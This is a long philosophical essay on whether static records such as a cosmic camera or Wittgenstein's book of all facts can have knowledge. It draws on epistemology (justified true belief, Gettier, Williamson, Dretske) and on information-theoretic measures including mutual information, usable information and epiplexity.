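# Can a static record of the universe know anything? Belief, change and the nature of knowledge

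## What does it mean to ask whether a record knows something?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people acquire it, and how it differs from a lucky guess. Its usual examples are people who know that it is raining or that Vienna is the capital of Austria. But maps, photographs, tree rings and hard disks also hold a great deal of information about the world, whether or not anyone looks at them. A static record is a physical structure whose state corresponds to facts but which does not itself do anything with that correspondence. Whether it could know what it records depends on what knowledge is, which philosophers dispute. The disagreement is clearest for records so large that, if they know nothing, missing facts cannot be the reason.

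Alex Flint, an independent researcher on AI safety, imagines one such record in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), a video camera that has travelled the cosmos and recorded it since the beginning of the universe. The post belongs to a series, *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), about what it would mean, at the level of physics, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. Flint asks what makes an artifact inscribed with instructions for building advanced technology so different from the camera and from an ordinary rock, so he introduces the camera as something that probably falls short of knowledge. He explains his practical reasons in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). He would like to be able to look inside a robot vacuum cleaner and find out whether it has acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, without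 having to trust its outputs. He would worry less if it had only stored some videos of people. He therefore reserves the word "knowledge" for what is "both informative and action-ready", and admits that this may stretch ordinary usage. His low opinion of the camera follows in part from that choice of word.

The other, older record comes from Wittgenstein's *Lecture on Ethics* (1965), which he prepared for a Cambridge audience sometime between September 1929 and December 1930. He asks his listeners to suppose that one of them is omniscient, knows every movement of every body and every state of mind of every human being who ever lived, and writes it all down in a big book. This book "would contain the whole description of the world". Wittgenstein wanted to show that it would contain no ethical judgment, since it would describe a murder on the same level as a falling stone, and he never asks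 whether the book knows anything.

His example still raises the question. In it, the author knows everything in the book. When the author closes the book, are there two omniscient things in the room, or only one? If the author dies that night, does anything in the room still know what he knew? Most people would say that the man knew and the book does not, but it is harder to say why, because the facts are the same in both.

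### Four questions about a record

People who talk about "the knowledge in" a record may have any of four questions in mind.

Someone who asks whether a record knows something may be asking whether it carries information, that is, whether learning the record's state would make a person less uncertain about the state of something else. This condition is easy to meet, and both Flint's camera and a footprint meet it.

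People who ask whether a record knows something may be asking whether it contains knowledge that others could take from it, as when someone says that there is a lot of knowledge in a library. In Flint's example, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that the map constitutes knowledge just because nobody used it. One commenter on his post replied that the same reasoning would apply to a go-kart that merely logs its sensor readings, since somebody could retrieve the log just as somebody could have boarded the ship. Flint had ranked that go-kart below one that anticipates the turns ahead. The commenter suggested distinguishing how much knowledge a thing contains, regardless of who has access to it, from how easily a given agent can extract it. Another commenter thought that people count the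 sunken map as knowledge only because they expect someone nearby to be able to read a map. Both comments seem right, and both involve someone other than the record reading it.

Another question is whether the record itself knows anything, that is, whether it is a subject that has knowledge rather than a place where knowledge is written down. A library may contain knowledge of Roman plumbing in the sense that a visitor could learn about it there. The claim that the library knows how the Romans laid their pipes needs a further argument.

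Finally, a record may describe beings who know. Wittgenstein's book includes every state of mind, so if the murder he mentions had a witness, the book records that she knew who did it. Wittgenstein remarks that a reader of the book might read about the pain or rage that other people felt on hearing of the crime. That pain belongs to the people described. It seems obvious that the witness's knowledge likewise belongs to her, although this may need defending because a complete description of every mind is such a strange object.

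Someone can consistently hold that the book of all facts carries information, contains knowledge for its readers and describes countless knowers, and still deny that it knows anything.

### What "static" can mean

The word "static" is also ambiguous. A natural reason for denying that a book knows anything is that it just sits there, but only one meaning of "static" gives a good reason to doubt that a thing knows.

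A woman in dreamless sleep is static in the sense that nothing is happening with her belief about her own name, though her heart is beating and her brain is busy with other things. She can still use the belief. If someone wakes her and asks her name, she will answer.

A book is static in the sense that it cannot do anything with its content on its own. It can still change, as when its paper yellows, and the cosmic camera, which is static in the same sense, adds footage at every moment. But no page of the book corrects another, and footage of an approaching asteroid does not make the camera move out of the way. Nothing that happens to the book or the camera happens because of what its content is about.

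The whole of spacetime may be static in yet another sense. On the block universe view, past, present and future all exist, so the whole does not change. A record that matched such a universe event for event would be changeless because it covered every time, rather than because it was fixed at one moment. The block still contains change, as a difference between its parts. For example, a girl cannot read at four but can at seven.

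A lack of present activity doesn't rule out knowledge, since people keep nearly all of their knowledge while they sleep. The changelessness of the whole block doesn't rule it out either, since then nobody in a block universe would ever know anything, and the seven-year-old plainly knows things she did not know at four. Only the book's inability to do anything with its content looks like a serious obstacle to knowing, and someone still has to show that knowing requires that ability.

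### Knowledge as justified true belief

Philosophers distinguish propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is the case, from acquaintance and from skill. Susan may know that Alyssa is a musician, know Alyssa, and know how to ride a bicycle. People who say that a record can know something mean propositional knowledge, and they don't suppose that a complete cycling manual could ride a bicycle.

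*The Analysis of Knowledge* (Jonathan Jenkins Ichikawa and Matthias Steup, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) sets out the traditional analysis of knowledge, known as "JTB" for justified true belief. On this analysis, a subject S knows a proposition p exactly when p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. Writers often treat JTB as the view that philosophers held for centuries, but according to Ichikawa and Steup, its twentieth-century critics were the first to state it.

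The book of all facts contains nothing false, but truth alone is not enough for knowledge. Knowing is a relation that a subject has to a truth. If someone flips a coin and nobody looks, it may be true that the coin landed heads without anyone knowing it.

Epistemologists called process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. A good camera seems to come close to meeting this standard, because it is about as reliable as anything, but it produces footage rather than beliefs. The same problem arises if justification depends instead on the subject's evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes having good reason to believe something from believing it in an appropriate way. Suppose Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and believes the neighbourhood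 is dangerous because a black cat crossed the street. She has good reason for her belief but does not hold it for that reason, and the basis on which she holds it matters most for knowledge. The book of all facts arguably contains the evidence for every truth, like the evidence Ingrid neglects, but to come closer to knowledge it would have to believe something on the strength of that evidence.

On this analysis, whether the record knows anything depends on whether it believes anything. The record is true, but there is nothing to justify until there is a belief. Some epistemologists think there is also a weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief, as when a teacher asks how many of her students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria and does not care how they learned it. This weak sense still requires belief, so a student who has no belief about Vienna does not know that it is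 the capital.

Ichikawa and Steup use "belief" to mean outright belief, which is closer to being committed to something, or sure of it, than to thinking it likely. It is hard to see how a printed page could be committed to what is printed on it. A few philosophers, notably Colin Radford, have argued that a person can know something without believing it, but Radford's example is an examinee who has learned and retained his history, and most epistemologists still hold that knowledge requires belief.

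The analysis also has a famous flaw, which Gettier showed with an example in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). A company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get a job, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without realising it. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but Gettier concludes that he doesn't know it, because the belief is true due to the coins in his own pocket, while he bases it on the coins in Jones's.

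Epistemologists have spent decades looking for a further condition that would exclude such luck. One early proposal was that the subject must not have inferred the belief from anything false, but other cases of lucky true belief involve no inference at all. No analysis has won wide acceptance. This dispute has limited bearing on whether a record can know anything. Gettier's case shows that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, and the usual repairs add a condition while still requiring belief. A book that believes nothing therefore doesn't know anything on these accounts, whatever the added condition is.

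### Knowing as a basic mental state

Williamson (2000) offers another way to read the failure of those repairs. In "A State of Mind", a chapter of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, he argues that knowing is not belief plus further conditions, and that philosophers should stop looking for those conditions. Knowing something may well require that it is true and that one believes it, but it does not follow that knowledge can be analysed as true belief plus something else. He compares this with colour. Everything red is coloured, but the only thing one can add to being coloured to get being red is being red itself.

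Williamson's positive account starts from factive attitudes, which one can have only to truths. A person can see that it is raining only if it is raining, and can remember that it was raining only if it was. Some factive attitudes, such as forgetting, are processes, and others are states. He proposes that knowing is the most general factive state, so anyone who sees that it is raining, or remembers that it was, thereby knows it. On this account, knowing is a state of mind in its own right, as much as hoping or fearing.

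Being static does not by itself prevent a record from knowing something, because knowing is a state, and nothing has to happen while it lasts. English grammar reflects this, since we can say "she is proving that there are infinitely many primes" but not "she is knowing that there are infinitely many primes."

The rest of the account gives much less support to the idea that records know things. According to Williamson, verbs like "know" typically take an animate subject and imply that the subject grasps the proposition. The first point is about usage and allows exceptions, but the second has more force. A person with no concept of chess can see Olga playing chess and later remember the scene, but he cannot see or remember *that* she is playing chess. Flint's camera is at best in this person's position. It has recorded every game anyone ever played, but nothing in the footage separates those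 scenes from scenes of people fidgeting with small wooden objects.

Williamson says that grasping a proposition includes some minimal ability to deal rationally with it. A book has no such ability, even though it contains the sentence "Olga is playing chess" and so may seem better off than the camera. Williamson makes this remark in passing while answering an objection and doesn't argue for it at length, so it would be rash to rest the whole case against the book on it. Still, the book has the same deficiency as before, since it can't do anything with the sentence it contains.

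Defenders of the traditional analysis must first find out whether the record believes anything, while Williamson must first find out whether it has a mind that could be in any such state. In practice the two questions are closely related. Williamson finds no clear counterexample to the principle that whoever knows something believes it, and he suggests that believing something is roughly treating it as if one knew it, above all by relying on it when reasoning about what to do.

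### Belief at rest, and five cases

An occurrent belief is one a person is using or has in mind at the moment. A dispositional belief is one a person holds while not using it, like a sleeper's belief about her own name.

Almost everything that anyone believes at a given moment is dispositional. Someone who thinks a book can know things may therefore fairly ask why a sleeper believes that her name is her name, while the book believes nothing, when neither is doing anything with the information. Williamson gives part of an answer: the difference between believing something and merely fancying it depends in part on how one would reason and act in circumstances that may never arise. If so, we can't tell a believer from a record by looking only at what each is doing now. We have to ask what each would do in other circumstances, and why that should matter to belief.

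Five cases put different pressures on any answer.

- The cosmic recorder is Flint's camera. Its footage is accurate, and the events themselves produced it, so it tests whether faithful recording is enough for knowledge.
- The book of all facts is Wittgenstein's. It consists of statements, which can be true in the way that beliefs can, and it includes a description of every mind.
- A rock bears traces of whatever has struck or warmed it, though nobody made it to record anything. Anyone who credits the camera with knowledge on the ground that it carries information must find a reason to leave the rock out, or else let it in.
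- The sleeper knows her own name while she makes no use of it. If a theory demands present activity, it gets her wrong.
- A notebook holds an address that its owner wrote down and looks up when he needs it. Left in a drawer it is as inert as the book of all facts, but its owner relies on it, and he might say when asked that he knows the address before he has turned to the page.

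## Is carrying information about the world enough for knowledge?

When a woman learns where her keys are, something in her brain comes to depend on their location. If she had left them in the car, her brain would now be in a different state. The cosmic recorder's footage depends on events in the same way, and on far more of them. Someone who thinks the recorder knows what it has recorded can argue that this dependence is all that knowledge physically is, and that believing, reasoning and acting are things people then do with their knowledge.

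This view correctly implies that the sleeper still knows her name, because her brain carries that information even while she isn't using it. We can also apply the view without deciding in advance which things have minds. That appealed to Flint, who wanted a test he could apply to any region of a shipping container full of plants, animals and computers without first knowing which of them were agents.

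Flint first tried the idea that knowledge accumulates in a region as the region comes to look more like its surroundings. A sailor's chart passes this test as he fills it in, because the lines on the paper have the same layout as the coast. But if he stores the chart as a computer file, the memory cells look nothing like a coast, even though no detail of the coastline is lost, and someone who inspected them at a single moment might never recognise a map. Both the chart and the file would have been different if the coast had been different. Flint next tried using information theory to measure this dependence.

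### Counting bits

The entropy of a thing X, written H(X), is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out what state X is in, if one asks them as efficiently as possible. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability p of each state by log₂(1/p) and adds up the results. The mutual information between X and Y is then

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. If X and Y have nothing to do with each other, finding out both takes as many questions as finding out each separately, and the mutual information is zero. If the state of one gives away something about the other, the formula counts the questions saved.

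Suppose someone puts an object in one of eight boxes, each equally likely, and a memory cell then stores a number from 1 to 8. Let X be the object's position and Y the stored number. Three yes-or-no questions are enough to find the object, so the entropy H(X) is 3 bits. If the memory is always right, H(Y) is also 3 bits, and so is H(X,Y), because only eight combinations of position and number can occur. The mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits, which is all the information there is about the object's position.

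Now suppose the memory is right half the time and otherwise stores one of the other seven numbers at random. Eight combinations are correct, with probability 1/16 each, and 56 are incorrect, with probability 1/112 each. The joint entropy is ½ × log₂16 + ½ × log₂112, or about 5.4 bits, so the memory carries 3 + 3 − 5.4, or about 0.6 bits. This is less than half of 3 bits because a reader of the memory can't tell which entries are correct. If the memory went blank whenever it would otherwise have been wrong, it would carry 1.5 bits.

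A third memory has a fault that makes it store the next number up, so it holds 6 when the object is in box 5, and 1 when the object is in box 8. Every entry is false, yet the mutual information is the full 3 bits, because anyone who understood the fault could find the object every time. Mutual information measures how closely two things depend on each other, and a record can depend closely on the facts while misstating all of them. A defender of the view can reply that the faulty memory knows where the object is but expresses it badly, which follows from the view but is a strange thing to say about a memory cell.

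### A record of the only possible universe

These calculations all assumed that the object could have been in any of eight boxes. If it could only ever have been in box 5, H(X) is zero and H(X,Y) equals H(Y), so the mutual information is zero however good the memory is. Flint noticed that one can't compute mutual information from a single snapshot of two objects. He therefore imagined running the system many times from different starting points and seeing how the state of the region varies with the state of everything else.

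How much information the cosmic recorder carries depends on which other histories were possible and how probable each was, and nobody can rerun the universe to find out. Two people can therefore agree about the camera, its footage and the actual history, but disagree about how much information the recorder carries. One who thinks the universe could have begun in countless ways will credit it with an enormous number of bits, while one who thinks the laws of nature and the initial conditions could not have been otherwise must say it carries none.

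This shows that the amount of information in a record depends on what else could have happened, as well as on the record and what did happen. It doesn't show that the recorder is ignorant, and engineers can cope with the problem because the range of situations their devices will meet is usually clear enough. But if knowledge were nothing more than information, what a person knows would also depend on what else could have happened. Her knowledge of where her keys are would vanish if it turned out that the universe could only have gone one way, which most people would find hard to accept.

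### Knowledge as what a state rules out

Computer scientists have a stricter definition along the same lines, which needs a range of possibilities but no probabilities. Its background is a contrast that Rosenschein (1985) drew in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* between two ideas of what a machine knows. On the usual view at the time, a machine knew a fact if its state encoded a sentence stating that fact, or other sentences that implied it. By that standard the book of all facts seems to know everything, because the sentences are in it. The rival approach, called situated automata, defines knowledge by how the machine's state relates over time to the state of its surroundings, so the machine doesn't have to contain any sentences. According to the survey entry *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, the two researchers specified agents in a logic of knowledge and then compiled the specifications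 into digital machines that contained no symbolic expressions.

*What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) states the definition exactly for a system made up of an environment and some components, each with its own local state. A component knows p if p is true in every possible state of the whole system in which that component has the same local state as it has now.

A card game illustrates the definition of knowledge in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995). A dealer gives two players one card each from a pack of three, A, B and C, and leaves the remaining card face down. There are six possible deals. A player who holds A knows that her opponent holds B or C, because that is true in both of the deals in which she holds A, but she doesn't know which. The definition doesn't require a knower to be a person, so a wooden rack holding card A would know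 just as much. *Reasoning About Knowledge* accepts results of this kind and says that it is useful to ascribe knowledge "even to wires".

Applied to the eight boxes, the definition gives these results:

| Memory | How often it is correct | Mutual information | What it knows about the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | always | 3 bits | which box |
| Always one too high | never | 3 bits | which box |
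| Right half the time, otherwise blank | half the time | 1.5 bits | which box, when not blank |
| Right half the time, otherwise random | half the time | 0.6 bits | nothing |
| Stuck at 5 | one time in eight | 0 bits | nothing |

The definition is stricter than a count of bits. A memory that errs at random counts as ignorant even when it is right, because it might have held the same number if the object had been somewhere else. But any object counts as knowing something if its state rules out at least one possibility that might have been realised. By this definition, a footprint that only a boot could have left knows that a boot was there, and the cosmic recorder would be an ideal knower. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi call a component's knowledge cumulative if its present state always fixes the whole sequence of states it has been through, and they remark that this generally takes unlimited memory.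 A camera that never erases anything has cumulative knowledge if we stipulate that it cannot malfunction. If there is even one possible situation in which a fault produces the same footage of a battle without the battle taking place, the camera does not know that the battle took place.

The definition also implies that a component knows everything that follows from what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. If a component knows p, then p is true in every possible situation in which the component is in its present state. If q follows from p, then q is true in all those situations too, so the component also knows q. One commenter on Flint's series, who writes as duck_master, gave the example of waking up that morning not knowing what 384,384 × 20,201 was, then using a calculator to find that it was 7,764,941,184. On the possible-situations definition, he had known the product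 all along, because it is the same in every possible situation. For the same reason, the calculator knew it before anyone switched it on, and every rock knows it too. Mutual information has the opposite problem. The product could not have been different, so it has zero entropy and nothing can carry any information about it. Neither approach accounts for what changed when he read the answer.

The definition also has the odd consequence that if a component does not know something, it knows that it does not know it, and this applies even to a rock. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi acknowledge that philosophers have objected to such principles as an account of human knowledge. They reply that they are defining an external notion, for a designer who is reasoning about a system from outside. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of the 1995 book, likewise says that agents need not compute what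 they know or be able to answer questions based on it. The chapter does not treat any one model of knowledge as the right one.

The notion is useful to designers. Suppose Alice sends Bob the message "Hello" over a line that may or may not be working, and Bob receives it. Bob now knows that the line is up, but Alice doesn't, since her state would be the same if the message had been lost. An engineer working out whether two computers can safely act together needs to track this difference. Halpern and Moses (2000), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, accordingly treat communication as changing a system's state of knowledge. This doesn't require the computers to be knowing subjects. Under the definition, what a component knows is what a designer could infer from its state if she knew every way the system might behave, so the definition is a precise account of the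 knowledge that a record contains for an ideally informed reader.

### The rock and the computer's case

Flint rejected mutual information because, by that measure, knowledge seemed to be almost everywhere. He imagined a computer in the shipping container that uses a camera to find an object and stores the object's location. The computer's mutual information with its surroundings goes up, as it should. But light reflected from the object also hits the computer's metal case, where each photon may disturb an electron or break a chemical bond. Over time the case acquires an imprint that depends on where the object is, but it would be odd to say that the case has found the object too. A rock orbiting the Earth likewise picks up traces of human affairs.

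His other counterexample concerns self-knowledge. The mutual information between any object and itself is the object's entropy, so a rock is always a perfect map of itself. A computer that examines its own circuits under an electron microscope should be learning something, but by this measure it can't gain any knowledge. A commenter suggested asking instead whether one part of the computer, such as its memory, is gaining information about the rest. That seems to solve the self-knowledge problem.

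The computer's case is harder to dismiss. One reply was that its traces are so delicate that a rough measurement would lose them, but would still pick up the location stored in the computer. Another commenter pointed out that light from the object is mixed with countless other influences, and that such mixing can destroy information altogether. Suppose A and B are independent tosses of a fair coin, and C records only whether they match. C depends on A, but someone who sees only C learns nothing about A. If the other influences on the case are just as unpredictable, someone examining the case may learn very little about the object.

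Flint probably overstated how much information the case and the rock carry. But the objection still holds if we put a photographic plate in the container in place of the bare metal. The plate robustly records the object's position in marks anyone can see, yet it seems wrong to say that the plate knows where the object is.

The difficulty also arises for things with minds. Flint observes that light from a person's surroundings constantly strikes the hairs on their head, which may correspond to those surroundings in more detail than any model in the person's mind. Suppose a man quietly enters the room behind a woman who is reading. Light from him reaches the back of her head and slightly changes the state of her hair. If carrying information were enough for knowledge, part of her would know that he had come in. But she doesn't know it, and she will be startled when he speaks. A defender of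 the view can say that her hair knows and she doesn't, but must then explain which of the information in her body is hers, and that explanation will have to mention something besides information.

Some commenters accepted that a rock can have knowledge. According to duck_master, mutual information is basically the right definition, and all of Flint's supposed counterexamples are cases of knowledge. On this view, how much a rock knows depends on the level at which one describes it. It knows about human affairs if it is described down to its last particle, but little beyond its own composition and larger cracks if it is described as an ordinary lump of stone. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on such a view. The answer was that knowledge of a particular fact can be absent when nothing connects the thing with that fact. This is a fair reply and shows that the view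 isn't empty, but it still leaves us with no word for what the woman lacks when the man comes in.

Later in the exchange, duck_master proposed instead that a thing knows a fact if it contains a sufficiently simple representation of it. Flint doubted that simplicity is what ultimately matters. If he carved the moon's path into a piece of wood night after night, he argued, the marks would be a very simple representation, but unlike a textbook of Newtonian mechanics, they would not put anyone in a position to act.

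A more cautious proposal was to start with a minimal sense of "know" and build on it. In that sense, an object knows about something if there is mutual information between them, and even a screw has a kind of know-how, since it fits holes of the right size. The proposal then adds richer notions. An object learns if experience makes it better at bringing about some goal, and a piece of information is accessible if it contributes to that improvement. If an event slightly rearranges a sleeper's cells and she never notices, it leaves information in her that is not accessible. Flint liked the plan's simplicity but pointed out that it now needs a definition of a goal. The proposal concedes most of what its opponents want, because it still says that a rock knows things but introduces other terms for whatever the rock lacks.

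### Belief that information causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that knowledge requires belief as well as information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he proposed that a person knows that something is so when the information that it is so causes or sustains her belief that it is so. By his strict definition, a signal carries the information that a courier has arrived only if the probability of the arrival is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and would be lower without the signal.

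Dretske argues that information can cause a belief, even though it may seem too abstract to cause anything. In his example, a spy waiting for a courier has arranged a special pattern of knocks. If the pattern convinces the spy that the courier is at the door, the information has caused his belief, because the pattern is the feature of the sound that carries the information. If he is so nervous that any noise at the door would have convinced him, his belief may be true, but the information didn't cause it and he doesn't know that the courier is there.

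A threshold lower than probability 1 would cause problems, even though requiring 1 seems extreme. If 99 percent were enough, a person could know each of a hundred independent facts even though the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 percent. Critics objected that almost any signal might mislead, so the requirement would leave people knowing next to nothing. Dretske replied that remote possibilities, such as a fault that nobody has reason to suspect in a gauge that has always worked, don't count against the signal. This reply is sensible, but it makes his account, like the others, depend on a decision about which possibilities matter.

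He also requires belief, which he argues instruments lack. A photograph of a cup of coffee carries the information that there is coffee in the cup, but only along with how full the cup is, what colour it is and how the light falls on it. Someone who looks at the photograph can come to believe just that there is coffee in the cup. A voltmeter's reading carries the information about the voltage together with everything that follows from it by logic or the laws of nature, and nothing in the instrument singles out one item. Believing one particular thing, without believing all its consequences, therefore takes more than carrying information.

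This deals with logical omniscience, because a person's beliefs don't include everything that follows from them. It also rules out the cosmic recorder, whose footage contains everything at once. The book of all facts is a harder case for Dretske, since each of its sentences states one thing. But the sentences do this because the book's readers and writers understand the language, and no sentence is more useful to the book than any other.

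### Records that are true by accident

Dretske's account needs information as well as belief because a record can be true without carrying information. In "The Library of Babel" (1941), Jorge Luis Borges describes a library that holds every possible 410-page book in an alphabet of 25 symbols. Its books include a true account of the reader's death and vast numbers of false ones. The library as a whole would contain the same books whatever had happened in the world, so its mutual information with history is zero. A book picked at random also carries no information about history, even if every sentence in it happens to be true.

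If a librarian compared the books with the world and kept only the true one, that book would carry information about the world. All of that information would come from the librarian's selection, because each book has about 1.3 million characters and picking one out takes around 6 million bits, as many as it would take to write it from scratch.

Chloe Thompson, another commenter on Flint's series, proposed a measure that also counts accidental records. It takes the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of some fact, and subtracts the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also consult the record. The difference is how much information the record contains about the fact. The measure applies to a single record and a single history, so it does not require a range of other possible universes, and for the same reason it cannot exclude luck. If someone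 puts a dot on a map at random and it happens to mark an object's position, the map counts as containing knowledge of where the object is. Thompson thought this an advantage, because we could then assess an inscribed rock from outer space without knowing how the inscription came about. She added that averaging over many cases could exclude chance, but later noted that the result is then close to ordinary mutual information.

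No measure seems able to both detect coincidental matches and look only at the actual record and the actual world. Whether a match between the two is a coincidence depends on what the record would have been like if the world had been different, so a measure has to take those other possibilities into account.

Suppose there are two copies of the book of all facts, identical to the last comma. Wittgenstein's omniscient author wrote one, and a machine that prints letters at random produced the other. They are equally true, and no one could tell them apart by inspecting the pages. Someone who has good reason to trust the author can come to know things by reading his copy. If she picks up the machine's copy by mistake and believes what she reads, her beliefs will all be true but won't be knowledge, because they are true by luck, as in Gettier's case.

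## Can a measurement tell a working model from a mere recording?

Flint would worry less about his robot vacuum cleaner storing videos of a household than about it having a model of human psychology. But the videos have more mutual information with the household, because they contain everything about it that went into the model and much that the model leaves out, such as the colour of everyone's socks. If knowledge were just mutual information, a vacuum cleaner that deleted its videos and kept the model would usually know less.

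### The data-processing inequality

A theorem called the data-processing inequality guarantees this result. Let X be some facts about the world, R a recording, and M a model that a computer has worked out from R alone. We can add up what R and M together reveal about X in two ways, depending on which of them we look at first:

I(X;R) + I(X;M|R) = I(X;M) + I(X;R|M)

I(X;M|R) is the extra information the model gives about X to someone who already has the recording. It is zero because the computer got no further data from X. I(X;R|M) is the extra information the recording gives about X to someone who already has the model. It can't be negative, because learning something never makes a person more uncertain on average. I(X;M) equals I(X;R) minus I(X;R|M), so it cannot exceed I(X;R).

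Suppose R specifies which of eight equally likely boxes an object is in, and M indicates only whether it is in one of the first four. R carries 3 bits about the object's position and M carries 1. Someone who has only M would gain the other 2 bits by consulting R.

The words "from R alone" matter because, if engineers built some psychology into the vacuum cleaner's software, its model may contain information about people that isn't in the videos. But a second vacuum cleaner that stored the same videos and software, without ever running the software, would have at least as many bits as the first.

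This is a theorem, so no method of building models can get around it. When a machine turns footage into an understanding of people, something improves, but the machine's mutual information with those people does not increase.

### Digital abstraction layers

Before he drew this conclusion, Flint tried counting only some of the information in a thing. The electrons in a computer's memory cell can be arranged in a great many ways, but engineers sort these arrangements into two groups, "high" and "low". Someone who knows which group every cell is in can predict what the computer will do next without knowing where any particular electron is. Flint calls a grouping with this property a digital abstraction layer. DNA has one too. Many slightly different arrangements of atoms count as the same base, and since there are four bases, each position in the sequence can hold two bits.

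Most groupings don't have this property. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. If we know only whether the number of cells that are on in each row is even or odd, we generally can't predict whether those numbers will be even or odd at the next step.

Flint suggested that knowledge might be the mutual information between the groups in such a layer and the detailed state of the world. This definition would exclude the faint traces of light on a computer's case, which play no part in how the computer works. It would also allow a computer, but not a rock, to learn about itself, since the computer's memory can gain information about its circuits.

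A data recorder is a counterexample to the proposal. A computer that only saves every image from its camera stores them in the same kind of memory cells that would hold a model, so the images count in full and the data-processing inequality still applies. Rohin Shah, who summarised Flint's series for an AI alignment newsletter, pointed out that by this definition a camera that recorded constantly would accumulate far more knowledge than a human, although the human is much better at building models and acting on them. Flint was willing to say that the recorder gains some knowledge, but he found it strange that replacing the recording with a model could never count as a gain.

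The proposal also fails to exclude durable marks. Whether a rock has a scratch today strongly predicts whether it will have one tomorrow, so grouping rocks by their visible scratches seems to satisfy the definition. The same is true of the marks on a photographic plate. A digital abstraction layer picks out information that lasts in an orderly way, and a recording holds such information just as a model does.

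### What a limited reader can extract

The commenter duck_master pointed out that a machine can contain information that is of no use for action, and gave the example of a computer that stores only a cryptographic hash of everything it observes. A hash is a short string that is easy to calculate from a file but practically impossible to turn back into the file. Chloe Thompson, whose measure based on program length was described earlier, also wanted to capture how hard it is to get information out of a record. She soon noticed that program length doesn't capture this, because a program that tries every possible key to a code can be very short even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

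Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, take a different approach, which is to specify what the reader can do. They start with a set V of ways of making predictions. Each member of V looks at the record X and assigns probabilities to the possible values of some fact Y. If it gave probability p to the value that turns out to be correct, its penalty is log₂(1/p), so a confident correct prediction costs nothing and a prediction of 1/2 costs one bit. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any member of V can achieve with the record, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference:

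I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible way of making predictions, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the two can differ greatly.

Suppose a diarist records the weather in code, and each day is equally likely to be rainy or dry. He writes a random 0 or 1 on the left-hand page, then writes the same digit on the right-hand page if it rained and the other digit if it didn't. Together the two pages show whether it rained, so they carry one bit about the weather. Now suppose a reader can look at any one page but cannot compare two. Neither page alone helps him predict the weather. The best he can do is give rain a probability of 1/2, so his penalty is still one bit and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. If a clerk compares the pages and writes "rain" or "dry" on a third page, the reader can predict the weather perfectly, and the usable information rises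 to one bit. The diary's mutual information with the weather is still one bit, because the clerk used only what was already on the two pages.

Xu and colleagues make the same point with RSA, a widely used encryption method. With unlimited computing power, anyone who has the public key could work out the original message from the encrypted one, so the two have the same mutual information with any fact. In practice, a person can learn much more about what the message says from the original. Decryption therefore increases usable information, which means that usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality.

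Unlike mutual information, which is the same both ways, usable information also depends on direction. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product may be practically impossible, so the primes provide far more usable information about the product than it provides about them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a reader who can only make linear predictions. Suppose a gauge shows −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and an alarm sounds whenever it does not show 0. The gauge determines whether the alarm sounds, but the best straight line through the three cases is flat, so the gauge doesn't help that reader predict the alarm.

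This measure explains much of Flint's reaction to the vacuum cleaner. If the reader is the small program that steers the vacuum, hours of video may give it almost no usable information about what people will do next, while a model that outputs "she is about to sit down" may give it a lot.

### Structure and noise

V must be chosen carefully, because if it included every program that runs quickly, it would include one with the private key already built in. The encrypted message would then count as usable, though nobody could find that program. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) criticise usable information for a related reason: it limits the time a reader has to use a method of prediction, but not the time it takes to find one. They would put a single limit on both.

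Finzi and colleagues also separate the regularities in data from its randomness, which earlier measures combine. Flint had asked what distinguishes a random string of symbols from one that states the fundamental laws of physics, since both may be hard to compress but only the laws would give a reader power over the world. Finzi and colleagues describe data in two parts, a program that captures its regularities and the further bits needed to specify it exactly. Among the programs that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that makes the whole description shortest. The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, and the average length of the remainder is its time-bounded entropy. A random string has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability, leaving nearly all of the description in the remainder.

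Researchers tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained neural networks to predict the last row from the first. The networks learned rule 15 almost at once and needed little epiplexity, the structure a limited learner can extract from data. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly and acquired a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short, and the first row fully determines the last in each case, so the differences came from what a limited learner could do with the data.

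Another experiment used records of chess games. One set of networks was trained on the moves followed by the final position, and another on the final position followed by the moves. Both orders contain the same information, but the second is harder to predict, and networks trained on it acquired more structure. Finzi and colleagues then trained both sets on new tasks. The two sets of networks did equally well at choosing the best move in chess puzzles, but those trained on the harder order were significantly better at judging which side was ahead. This is some evidence that epiplexity tracks what makes a model useful beyond its training data, though Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task.

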